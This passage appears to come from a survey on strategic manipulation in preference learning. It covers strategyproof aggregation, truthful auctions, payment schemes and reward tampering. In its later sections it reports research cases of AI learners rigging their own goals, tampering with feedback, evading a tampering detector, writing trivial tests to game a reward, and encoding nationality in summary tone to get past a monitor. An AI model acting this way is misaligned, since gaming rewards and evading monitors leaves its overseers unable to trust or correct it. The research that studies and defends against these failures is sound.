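With *k* raters, a strategyproof learner therefore achieves no more than 1/*k* of the best possible reward in the worst case. On a scale where the best policy gives each rater about 1 point, the learner falls short by at least (*k* − 1)/*k*. With three raters it may achieve only a third of the best reward, and with 40 raters only 2.5%. The argument assumes that the learner already knows the reported preferences perfectly, so more data does not help.

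Using a random rule does not avoid the bound either. A later theorem by Gibbard shows that a strategyproof random rule must mix dictatorships and rules limited to two candidates. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider raters who all have different favourites but share a second choice. A randomly chosen dictator picks an answer that pleases one rater, when the shared second choice would have pleased everyone almost as much as their own favourite.

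If no reward is negative, following a randomly chosen rater achieves, on average, at least 1/*k* of the best total. Each rater has a 1/*k* chance of getting their favourite, which is worth at least as much to them as the best compromise. The worst-case bound is therefore exact for such rewards.

The theorem applies to rules that must work for every possible set of preferences. It doesn't cover taking the median of ideal lengths, because some preferences cannot occur in that case. For example, nobody whose ideal is 400 words prefers 100 to 200. A developer who can rule out enough preferences or policies may do better than 1/*k*.

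### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that depends on a restriction of this kind. They assume that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of *d* known features, such as length and humour, and that a policy can set the average of each feature anywhere in its range, independently of the others. The achievable averages form a box, or hyperrectangle. A rater's best policy has each feature's average at the top of its range if the rater gives that feature a positive weight, and at the bottom if the weight is negative. Each feature therefore becomes a separate vote between two options, so raters gain nothing by exaggerating.

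Their method, the pessimistic median, has four steps:

1. Fit a separate set of weights to each rater's *n* comparisons.
2. Around each fit, mark out the region of weights that the data leave plausible.
3. For every combination of plausible weights, one set per rater, take the median of each weight across raters.
4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

If raters could report their weights directly, this rule would be exactly strategyproof. With limited data, an estimation error can change the sign of a median, so a lie may sometimes help. Apart from logarithms, the gain is at most of order κ√(*d*/*n*), where κ is larger when the rater's comparisons cover the possible policies poorly. If raters are honest, the bound on how far the policy's average reward falls short of the best is of order

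$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + \kappa^{*} k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where κ* measures coverage of the best policy only. If κ* is 1, the two terms are equal when each rater supplies *k*³ comparisons, or 64,000 each for 40 raters. Halving both terms takes four times as many raters and 64 times as many comparisons from each, 256 times the data in all. Pooling honest comparisons from raters who agree would need only four times the data to halve the error.

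The factor of *k* in the second term may be an artifact of the proof. If each rater's estimate of a weight moves by at most some amount, the median estimate moves by no more than that, so a better analysis might show that much less data is enough.

The box assumption is harder to defend. Suppose answers have a fixed length, which the policy divides between examples and explanation. Three raters value a full answer of examples at 3, 1 and 5 points, and a full answer of explanation at 2, 4 and 3.5. The medians are 3 for examples and 3.5 for explanation, so the learner gives only explanation. But the first rater, who prefers examples, can claim to value them at 5. This raises the median for examples to 5, and the learner switches to giving only examples. Real answers involve many such trade-offs. For example, an answer can't be both very short and very thorough.

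The limit on a liar's gain also requires each rater's own comparisons to cover every policy that a lie could bring about, whereas most guarantees for learning from a fixed dataset only require coverage of the best policy. If a feature differs between the answers in only 1% of a rater's comparisons, κ can be ten times as large as if it differed in all of them, and the rater then needs 100 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. Few raters supply that much data. If Ouyang and colleagues' 40 contractors had divided the 33,000 prompts equally, each would have ranked answers to about 800.

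One step in the proof of the error bound assumes that, with many raters, the median of their true weights is close to the average. This is true when preferences are symmetric but not when they are lopsided. If 60% of raters give length a weight of −0.1 and 40% give it a weight of 1, the average is 0.34, but the median stays at −0.1 however many raters there are. The method then chooses the shortest answers even though longer ones would give more total reward, so the √(*d*/*k*) term understates the loss.

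### Ordinary rater pools

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study a model that repeatedly chooses between two answers. They prove that raters cannot gain by lying if a separate vote settles each choice and extra support for an answer never makes the model less likely to give it. One such rule, which economists call a random dictatorship, picks a rater at random for each choice and gives the answer that rater would choose. Every rater can have an equal chance of being picked. A single trained model can reproduce this rule's average results because its own answers are random.

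This rule can also recover some of the reward that majority voting loses. In the earlier example of short and long answers, a majority vote gave 0.6 points per rater and the best policy gave 4. Following a random rater gave short answers 60% of the time, for an average of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.96 points.

Ordinary RLHF is close to this rule if raters always pick the answer they prefer and the model then chooses answers with the learned probabilities. Raters can't exaggerate in that case, because their choices are already as consistent as possible. But if honest choices are noisy, a rater can gain influence by answering more consistently than their true preferences imply.

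The result also changes if the policy always gives the highest-scoring answer. Learning from pooled comparisons then works like a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another option. A rater who likes A best and thinks B is its main rival can help A by ranking B last. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), raters become strategic once they understand the rule that combines their answers.

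In theory, a random dictatorship can lose almost all the achievable reward when a small group has a very strong preference and nearly everyone else has a weak preference the other way. Wojtowicz and colleagues looked for this pattern in real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers (2,387 raters). Across the four datasets, the rule lost only a limited fraction of the best total reward. In the kidney and food data, people differed mostly in how strongly they felt, not in what they wanted. The chatbot raters often wanted opposite things, and random dictatorship, ordinary RLHF and the policy with the highest total reward each left some of them worse off than if the model had chosen at random.

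This is good evidence that the 1/*k* bound is too pessimistic for many rater pools. But Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the strength of each preference from the rater's choices. Someone with an urgent need may make the same choices as someone with a mild but consistent taste, so choices alone can't show how often the worst case occurs.

Many paid raters also have little reason to promote their own views. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that OpenAI's contractors in the study by Ouyang and colleagues followed written instructions, and that it counted against applicants if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. Other raters may have no stable preference to promote. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts.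 Strategic lying is a greater concern when a developer learns from the public, because users and organised groups may care about the outcome and know how to influence it.

### Auctions that have to learn

*Characterizing Truthful Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms* (Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins, 2008) describes precisely how requiring truthfulness slows learning in online ad auctions. Each advertiser reports how much a click is worth to them. In each of *T* rounds, the auction shows one ad and records whether the user clicks. It has to learn which ads attract clicks while giving advertisers no reason to lie. A value learner has a similar problem if raters say how much they care about a kind of answer before anyone knows how well it works.

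If the bids are honest, a good algorithm has regret of order √*T*. Babaioff and colleagues prove that a deterministic auction with two advertisers must have regret of order at least *T*^(2/3) for honesty to be the best strategy whatever users click on. Ignoring constants, that means regret of at least 10,000 instead of 1,000 over a million rounds. The table shows how many rounds the learner needs to reach a given average regret.

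| Average regret per round | Rounds needed, bids known to be honest | Rounds needed, truthful auction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 0.001 | 1 million | 1 billion |

The slowdown comes from the payments. A truthful auction charges advertisers their bid for each click, minus a rebate that depends on how many clicks they would have received with lower bids. Calculating the rebate may require knowing whether users would have clicked on ads that the auction did not show. The auction can avoid this problem only by learning from rounds in which the bids do not affect which ad it shows.

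The simplest method shows the ads in turn for *m* rounds, then shows the one with the best estimate for the rest of the *T* rounds. The first phase loses about *m*. The estimates are then off by about 1/√*m*, which adds a loss of about *T*/√*m* over the remaining rounds. The two losses are equal when *m* = *T*^(2/3), so the total is about *T*^(2/3), which matches the lower bound apart from logarithmic factors. An ordinary algorithm does better because it keeps learning from the ads it shows for profit.

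The difference is even larger when one ad is clearly better than the others. Regret with honest bids then grows only as log *T*, but in a truthful auction it still grows as a power of *T*. For more than two advertisers, the proof also assumes that an advertiser can't transfer a round between two others by changing its bid. Devanur and Kakade independently found that truthful auctions lose revenue of the same order, *T*^(2/3).

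*A Dominant Strategy Truthful, Deterministic Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanism with Logarithmic Regret* (2017) keeps the definition of truthfulness but relaxes the measure of regret, counting only the losses from ads that are worse than the best by more than a chosen margin. Its result therefore doesn't contradict the lower bound, although it seems to.

Relaxing the definition of truthfulness can remove most of the gap. In *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation*, Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins (2010) let the auction randomize and require only that honesty be best on average over its random choices. The auction usually leaves each bid unchanged, but with a small probability μ it replaces the bid with a random lower one. If it lowers an advertiser's bid, it gives the advertiser a rebate, scaled up by 1/μ so that the average rebate is correct. What would have happened with other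 bids no longer needs to be calculated, and regret returns to order √*T*, apart from logarithmic factors.

| Honesty must be the best strategy | Order of regret | At a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever users click on, with no coin tosses | *T*^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Whatever users click on, on average over coin tosses | √*T* | 1,000 |
| On average over both clicks and coin tosses | √*T* | 1,000 |

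The weaker definition makes payments unpredictable. With μ at 1%, the auction may pay an advertiser up to 99 times the reported value of the clicks they received. A larger μ reduces the extreme payments but changes the choice of ads more often, and Wilkens and Sivan later proved that no general method has a better worst-case trade-off. An advertiser who dislikes risk might prefer a lie with a more predictable result.

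### Experts who want influence

Some raters care more about their own influence than about any particular outcome. If a learner gives more weight to people whose predictions have been accurate, these raters may have a reason to lie about what they believe. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017) study when this happens in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*.

The answer depends on the formula for scoring errors. Suppose an expert believes that an event has probability *b* and reports *p*. If the penalty is the absolute error, the expected penalty is

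$$b(1-p) + (1-b)p = b + p(1-2b)$$

With absolute error, the expected penalty is a straight line in the report *p*, so the best report is always 0 or 1. An expert whose belief *b* is 49% will report 0. If another expert is certain that the event will happen, their honest average is about 75%, but the learner receives reports of 0 and 1, which favor neither outcome. With squared error, the expected penalty is *b*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *b*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* = *b*. Honesty is then the best strategy under the standard algorithm, and the algorithm has the same performance guarantee as with honest experts.

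A developer who cares about absolute error can use a different formula to set the weights, but still loses some accuracy. With honest experts, a learner that chooses partly at random can bring its average loss as close as it likes to that of the best expert. Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that with selfish experts, no algorithm satisfying mild conditions can do this, whether or not it is truthful. Their best truthful method guarantees a loss of at most 2.62 times the best expert's. Deterministic methods can guarantee at most 2 times the best expert's loss when experts are honest, and a truthful one guarantees at most about 3.41 times when they are selfish. The standard deterministic rule can do worse with selfish experts, losing 4 times as much as the best expert.

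Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, assume that experts care about their share of the total influence. The standard algorithm is then open to manipulation even with squared error, because an expert's share also depends on how the others do. In their alternative, each expert in effect bets a fixed fraction η of their share π on their prediction:

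$$\pi_{\text{next}} = \pi\,\big(1 - \eta\,(\text{own loss} - \text{weighted average loss})\big)$$

An expert's new share falls in proportion to its own loss, so an expert maximises its expected share by minimising its expected loss, which means reporting honestly. With *n* experts and *T* rounds, the regret is at most 2√(*T* ln *n*), or about 3,000 for ten experts and a million rounds. This is the same order as the best guarantee for honest experts under general scoring rules. For squared error, though, an algorithm that assumes honest experts can keep its regret at order ln *n* regardless of *T*. Freeman and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm that gives experts a reason to be honest can do better than √*T* in that case.

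They also tested the method on forecasts of 267 American football games per season. Its regret was almost identical to that of a similar standard algorithm, but both did worse than Hedge, which has a better guarantee for squared error. Every algorithm received the same reports, so the test measures the loss from using a truthful rule but not the benefit of preventing lies.

Their guarantee covers experts who think only about the next round. Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, give the first methods with vanishing average regret that are exactly truthful for experts who care about any later round. For each past prediction, their method holds a lottery that picks one expert at random and gives them a penalty point with a probability that rises with their loss on that prediction. The learner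 then follows the expert with the fewest points. An expert who regards the rounds as independent minimises their chance of a point in every lottery by reporting honestly.

The table compares the known guarantees for scoring rules such as squared error, leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors. For honest experts, it uses the general guarantee rather than the better one for squared error.

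| What experts care about | Regret if the learner sees every report | Regret if it sees one report per round |
|---|---|---|
| Being honest | √(*T* log *n*) | √(*Tn*) |
| Influence in the next round | √(*T* log *n*) | √(*Tn*) |
| Influence in any later round | √(*Tn*) | *T*^(2/3)*n*^(1/3) |

With 100 experts and every report visible, the method for far-sighted experts needs about 22 times as many rounds as the other two to reach the same average regret. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that neither of their rates can be much improved, but they have no proof. They could be wrong, because a better algorithm has already improved the rate in the middle row, where the learner sees one report. Freeman and colleagues had achieved only *T*^(2/3) in that case, and Zimmert and Marinov (2024) then reached √(*Tn*) in *Incentive-compatible Bandits*. For deterministic auctions, however, Babaioff, Sharma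 and Slivkins proved that no algorithm can remove the gap.

### Paying for honest feedback

Payments can change what a rater gains from lying, so a developer doesn't have to discard information about how strongly raters feel. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes several payment schemes. In those based on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, each rater pays for the harm their report causes to others.

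Suppose 100 raters have the preferences from the earlier example, so 60 gain 1 point each from short answers and 40 gain 10 each from long ones. Honest reports favour long answers by 400 points to 60. No single rater changes the result, so no one pays, and the learner reaches the best policy. If one of the 60 claims to value short answers at 1,000 points, the learner switches. The other raters then get 59 points instead of 400, so the liar pays the difference of 341 points to gain 1.

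This scheme works against a single liar, but not against two who cooperate. If two raters each claim 1,000 points for short answers, the learner would choose short answers even without one of them. Neither rater changes the result alone, so neither pays. One person with two accounts could do the same. The scheme also treats willingness to pay as a measure of need, which favours richer raters. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they consider them impractical in many applications.

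Rewarding accurate reports is hard when there is no correct answer to check them against. Peer-prediction schemes pay raters according to how their reports relate to those of others. The simplest pays two raters when they agree, but that gives someone with an unusual opinion a reason to hide it. Under the Bayesian truth serum (Prelec, 2004), raters also predict how others will answer, and they earn more for giving answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. If raters expect 30% to prefer long answers and 40% say they do, those who chose long answers earn a bonus, so a minority can earn money by being honest. But if raters also care about the policy, the payment for honesty has to exceed what they could gain by lying to change it.

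The developer may not know how large that gain is. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026) studies how to learn people's preferences while setting incentives for them. Its algorithm alternates between incentives that test how people respond and incentives that look best on current estimates, and its average regret shrinks to zero. The theory covers games where the designer can see how people respond to each incentive. A developer who sees only labels can't directly observe whether a payment has made raters more honest.

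## Learners that influence their own feedback

Strategyproof rules and payments defend against raters who lie. They do not help when every rater is honest but the learner can choose whom to ask or change what people will answer. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies learners that work out their goal while already pursuing it. Such a learner collects reward according to whichever goal it ends up with, so it can gain by steering its learning towards an easy goal.

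### A child who chooses which parent to ask

In the running example, a child will become either a banker or a doctor and asks one parent which to be. The parent's answer becomes the child's goal. Banking is the easier goal and earns a reward of 10, while medicine earns 1. How much the child can influence the outcome depends on what it knows about its parents.

Suppose the child knows that its parents agree, but not which career they favour. Asking either one then reveals a fact that the child cannot change. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable if some rule η assigns goals to possible worlds μ, and the learner's belief in a goal *R* after a history *h* of actions and observations is an average over those worlds:

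$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

The learner's actions affect what evidence it sees, but not what the evidence is about.

Now suppose the child knows that its mother will answer "banker" and its father "doctor". It can pick its own goal by picking a parent, so the process is riggable. A process is unriggable if, from any point *h*ₘ onwards,

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid h_m, \pi)\,e(h) \quad \text{is the same for every policy } \pi$$

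where *e*(*h*) is the average of the reward functions that the learner considers possible after the complete history *h*, weighted by their probabilities.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable one can still be influenceable. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the child has a 50% chance of each goal whichever parent it asks, so the process is unriggable. But when the parents would disagree, the goal depends on which one the child asks, so no fact about the world determines it.

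An unriggable learning process can still lead an agent to learn the opposite of what its designers intended. In a chess example, a coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent normally earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions so that it earns the reward if its own side loses. The chance of a reward for a white win is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

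### Policies that are worse under every goal

Rigging can also waste reward. Suppose again that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother loses the child 1 point under either goal. The child still asks her, because it then gets 10 − 1 = 9 points, compared with 1 point if it asks its father. Yet asking its father would have scored higher under both goals, with 10 instead of 9 under the banker's reward function and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor's.

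Armstrong and colleagues say that a policy sacrifices reward with certainty if, from some point on, another policy is sure to do better under every reward function the learner might adopt. They prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never does this. They also prove that a process is riggable if and only if its reward functions can be relabelled so that the best policy sacrifices reward with certainty. Relabelling replaces each reward function with another while preserving weighted averages.

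The proof starts from a point where two actions, A and B, lead to different goals on average. It then relabels the rewards so that the goal reached through A gives 1 point for A and 2 for B, while the goal reached through B gives −1 for A and 0 for B. Both goals give one point more for B than for A. But the learner gets 1 point if it chooses A and 0 if it chooses B, so it chooses A. A riggable process wastes reward in this way unless the particular rewards attached to its goals prevent it.

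### What the counterfactual learner gives up

Any learning process can be turned into an uninfluenceable one by means of a counterfactual. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a reward function written on paper in an envelope. If a learner's goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the message itself. If its goal is whatever the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the learner on, writing a message achieves nothing. In general, the designers fix a default policy π and define the goal as the one that the original process would have reached under it:

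$$P(R \mid \eta_\pi, \mu) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi, \mu)\,P(R \mid h)$$

The experiment uses a grid of 12 squares, where a learner can ask its father or mother whether to become a banker or a doctor. The father stands one square west of the learner's starting point and the mother two squares east. Money, worth 10 to a banker, lies just to the north, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, just to the south. Every move subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The default policy is to walk straight to the mother, so her answer defines the correct goal. The standard learner adopts the answer of whichever parent it asks first, and if it asks neither, it gives the two goals equal weight.

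| What the learner knows in advance | Standard learner expects | Standard learner truly earns | Counterfactual learner earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, but on an unknown answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

Resistance slows learning only in the third row. The standard learner asks its father, who is nearer, and finishes in three moves, while the counterfactual learner needs five to consult its mother and come back. The two extra moves lower its score by 0.2 points. But the parents disagree half the time, and the standard learner then pursues the wrong career and earns −0.3. It averages 2.45, less than half its own estimate.

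In both rows, the counterfactual learner acts on what it already knows. In the first row, this resistance saves effort. Both learners know what the mother will say, but the standard learner cannot adopt the banker's goal until she says it, so it takes four extra moves to ask her. In the second row, the standard learner avoids asking because an answer would commit it to the less rewarding career. It goes for the money instead and earns nothing under the correct goal.

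An uninfluenceable learner can also save effort by treating a convenient source as evidence. If the parents disagreed only 3% of the time, acting on the father's answer would earn about 5.04 on average, slightly more than walking to the mother, so the counterfactual learner would ask the father too. It would switch to the mother once the chance of disagreement passed about 3.6%.

These savings depend on the designers defining the correct goal beforehand, which Armstrong and colleagues consider the main difficulty. A process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, because the learner can influence the modifications. Designers of an uninfluenceable process must therefore settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". If they choose the wrong default policy, the property that prevents manipulation will also prevent correction,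 because the learner will treat later objections as irrelevant to its goal.

Estimating the counterfactual can also leave much of the available feedback unused. A chatbot developer might estimate what people would have said without the chatbot's influence by polling only people who have never used it. If they make up 5% of the available raters, collecting the 1,025 votes from the earlier example takes a pool of 20,500 raters, unless the developer can model how using the chatbot has changed the others' answers.

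### Why some feedback has to be trustworthy

A learner that can corrupt its feedback in any way at all has no hope of learning from it. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give each state *s* a true reward between 0 and 1, but let the learner see only

$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

where *Ṙ* is the true reward and *C*ₛ is an unknown corruption that depends on the state. They prove a "no free lunch" theorem: if every reward function and every corruption is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy.

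One of their examples is a household robot that gets the maximum reward reading whenever it stands in the shower, perhaps because water short-circuits its sensor. Suppose it can either shower or bake cakes in each of 100 rounds, and the sensor always shows a reward of 1 for showering and 0 for baking. These readings could be correct, or baking could be worth 1 and showering 0, with the sensor reversing both. The robot sees the same readings in either world, so it behaves the same way. If it showers for 70 rounds, it earns 70 in the first world and 30 in the second. Whatever it does, its regret is at least 50 in one of the two worlds, and the worst possible regret is 100.

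The argument resembles the one behind the error floor for contaminated scores, except that here the corruption is unlimited, so the error need not be small. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider worlds where some states are known to be safe and the number of other states that are corrupt is capped. They show that even then, a learner that reasons correctly about possible corruption can suffer nearly the maximum regret. One solution is to let the learner receive feedback about a state while it is in a different one, so that a broken sensor in the shower is no longer its only source of evidence about showering.

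### Judging one action while taking another

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, apply this idea to actions. A supervisor scores how desirable an action is overall, including its later consequences, so the learner only has to maximise the score of its next action. At each step, the method works as follows:

1. The learner draws two actions from its current policy, independently of each other.
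2. It carries out the first and asks the supervisor about the second.
3. It uses the score to make the second action more or less likely in future.

Suppose a learner can either work, which deserves a score of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next score it receives. If it asks for feedback on the action it takes, working appears to earn 1 and tampering 10. With decoupling, it chooses the action it asks about independently of the action it takes. If it works half the time and tampers the other half, tampering raises the average score for both actions by 5, to 6 for working and 5 for tampering, so working still scores one point higher.

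In general, let δ(*k*) be the true score of the action *k* that the learner asks about, and *c* the corruption caused by the action it takes. The average training update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k)\big]$$

where ∇ log π(*k*) is the direction that makes *k* more likely. The two expectations in the last term separate because the actions are independent, and the average of ∇ log π(*k*) is always zero. Corruption therefore has no effect on the average update.

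Tampering adds noise to the scores. In the example, half of the scores are 10 points too high, which gives each action's scores a standard deviation of 5 points, while the true difference between the actions is 1 point. The learner would need to ask about 190 questions about each action to identify the better one with 95% confidence, whereas one question about each would be enough without tampering. The learner needs fewer extra questions as it tampers less.

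Independence is also easy to lose by accident. In a second version of the method, based on Q-learning, the policy changes during training and affects both draws. Tampering and questions about tampering then become correlated, because both are common in the same periods. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by weighting each score in inverse proportion to the chance of asking that question. In a simple test, the learner favoured the right action at least 80% of the time in 98% of runs with the correction, but in only 15% of runs without it.

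In their main experiment, the learner collects apples in a simulated 3D world. It receives feedback as the distance between two blocks, which it can push around. The table gives results for the version of decoupled approval described above.

| Method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
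| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary learning with a secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The learner with the secure reward had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate probably consists of accidents. Decoupled approval matched that rate. The detector caught all tampering by a learner that had not trained against it. But a learner that did train against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

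Decoupled approval earned about 7% less than the learner with the secure reward. Most of that loss cannot come from decoupling, since approval of the action taken earned slightly less than decoupled approval. A second task gives a better estimate of how much return decoupling loses, because its supervisor penalised tampering and both approval methods tampered in only 1% of episodes. Decoupling had no benefit there, and the return was 13.7 with it and 14.4 without it. The difference may be due to chance, since each method was run only twice and returns varied by up to a point between runs.

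These figures don't include the human time that supervision would take. The approval scores, over roughly 100 million steps, came from a neural network trained on the secure reward. A person who took four seconds to score each step would need about 111,000 hours. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithms use data inefficiently, but note that other approval-based methods have learned simple games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback. Decoupling also makes each score harder to give, because the supervisor has to imagine the results of an action the learner did not take.

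The guarantee assumes that corruption raises the scores of all actions equally. A chatbot that persuades a user that flattery is helpful breaks this assumption, because it raises the user's scores for flattery but not for criticism. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing and consider their assumption too strong for many real settings. They suspect the method still works if the learner rarely tries such actions, but they have not proved it.

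### Training on one step at a time

Approval without decoupling had already cut tampering from 78% to 18% in the apple world. The learner still tampered when it happened to pass the blocks, but it did not go out of its way to reach them, since it gained nothing from setting up a later opportunity. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) build a method on this effect in *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval).

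Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and all the rewards that follow. MONA credits it only with

$$r^{I}(s,a) + r^{A}(s,a)$$

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The learner can still carry out long plans, but only if the overseer recognises each step as useful.

In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A fixed model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. If a thorough set of tests and a trivial one each earn 0.1, and the code passes 70% of the thorough tests but all of the trivial ones, ordinary training credits the first step with 0.8 for thorough tests and 1.1 for trivial ones. MONA credits it with 0.1 either way, so training no longer favors trivial tests.

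With ordinary training, the model learned to cheat. After about 500 training steps, it typically repeated one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order and wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model earned a lower measured reward but did better on independent tests. Both models received the same feedback, so the protection required no additional labels. The experiment was somewhat artificial because the researchers had to tell the model to program badly so that it had room to improve.

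A second experiment measures how much reward is lost by training with MONA. A model summarised loan applications and then accepted or rejected them based on its own summaries, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4. The model trained the ordinary way scored higher, and the monitor penalised almost nothing because the model had learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries.

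The designers wanted the lower score in this case, but MONA would also pass up a good strategy that the overseer did not understand. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players and turned out to be brilliant. They prove that MONA finds the best policy if the overseer judges future rewards perfectly. If the overseer predicts the rewards that would follow under an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert. The loss therefore depends on how well the overseer can judge future rewards.

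Letting the overseer observe what happens next can improve its judgement, but it also brings the problem back. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary, the learner again used tone to convey nationality. Approval has to reflect whether a plan looks good in advance, so the overseer cannot use outcomes, which are some of the most informative data available.

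MONA also does not prevent manipulation that fits into a single step. A flattering answer that earns an immediate thumbs-up is one example, so MONA would not have removed the incentive behind ChatGPT's sycophancy in 2025. It does not stop a policy from exploiting errors in a fixed reward model either. Shorter steps would leave less room for manipulation, but they require more judgements from the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and fix those systems' failures.

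### When people's preferences change

All these methods assume that people have a true preference that the learner should not change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its model, a person's state of mind θ determines a reward function *R*_θ, and the learner's actions can change θ.

In one example, an AI system can show its user, Bob, conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes them at first and scores the first one −100. Seeing it makes him a believer, and he scores each later one +100. A learner that maximises the sum of Bob's scores as he gives them will convert him, because the total is positive after the third exposure. Recommender systems that maximise engagement over time have a similar objective.

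Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences would prevent this but create a different problem. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the learner first asks him, the learner's best policy is to keep him believing in them. Likewise, a therapy chatbot that learned a patient's preferences at the first session might keep encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that the patient would otherwise have come to question. A counterfactual learner avoids some of this by using what the patient would have wanted without the chatbot, but it would then ignore changes of mind that the therapy caused, which may be the reason for having therapy.

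Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to define what a learner should optimise when preferences can change. Each either rewards some undesirable influence or is so averse to risk that, in many settings, the only acceptable policy is to do nothing. The comparison does not rule out a better definition. A shorter planning horizon, as in MONA, removes some incentives to influence people but can create others. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

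Prohibiting only harmful influence would help, but such influence is hard to define. A reader commenting on *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* points out that if manipulation means any effect on a person's brain, avoiding it rules out all communication. The post defines manipulation as influence that leaves the person worse off. Under that definition, whether Bob was manipulated depends on whether the learner asks him before or after his conversion.

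## Policies that exploit errors in a reward model

A value learner can also fail when it doesn't manipulate people's preferences and every rater is honest, because training pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, found such errors in three leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation.

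### How training finds rare errors

Suppose a reward model scores ordinary answers correctly, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One answer in 10,000 is worthless, but the reward model scores it 6. A test on 1,000 answers has only about a 10% chance of including such an answer. But if a developer generates 100,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that answer will almost certainly be worthless, because the best ordinary answer will score only about 4.4.

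Reinforcement learning carries out a similar search gradually. If the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model has strength β, the policy that best balances reward against drift gives an answer *y* the probability

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where π₀ is the starting model and *r* the predicted reward. An answer's probability therefore grows exponentially with its score. The table shows the result for the reward model in the example.

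| Penalty strength β | Average score of ordinary answers | Share of answers that are worthless |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 1 | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 69% |

A strong penalty keeps the worthless answers rare, but it also limits how much the policy can improve, even if the reward model has no errors to exploit.

Developers can also correct the reward model with fresh feedback. They train the policy for a while, have raters judge a sample of its new answers, retrain the reward model with those judgements added to the data, and continue. This finds errors efficiently because training has already steered the policy towards answers that the reward model overrates. Before training, raters would have to see about 10,000 answers to find a worthless one. Once 69% of the policy's answers are worthless, a sample of two has a 90% chance of including at least one.

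### A dispute about the extra feedback

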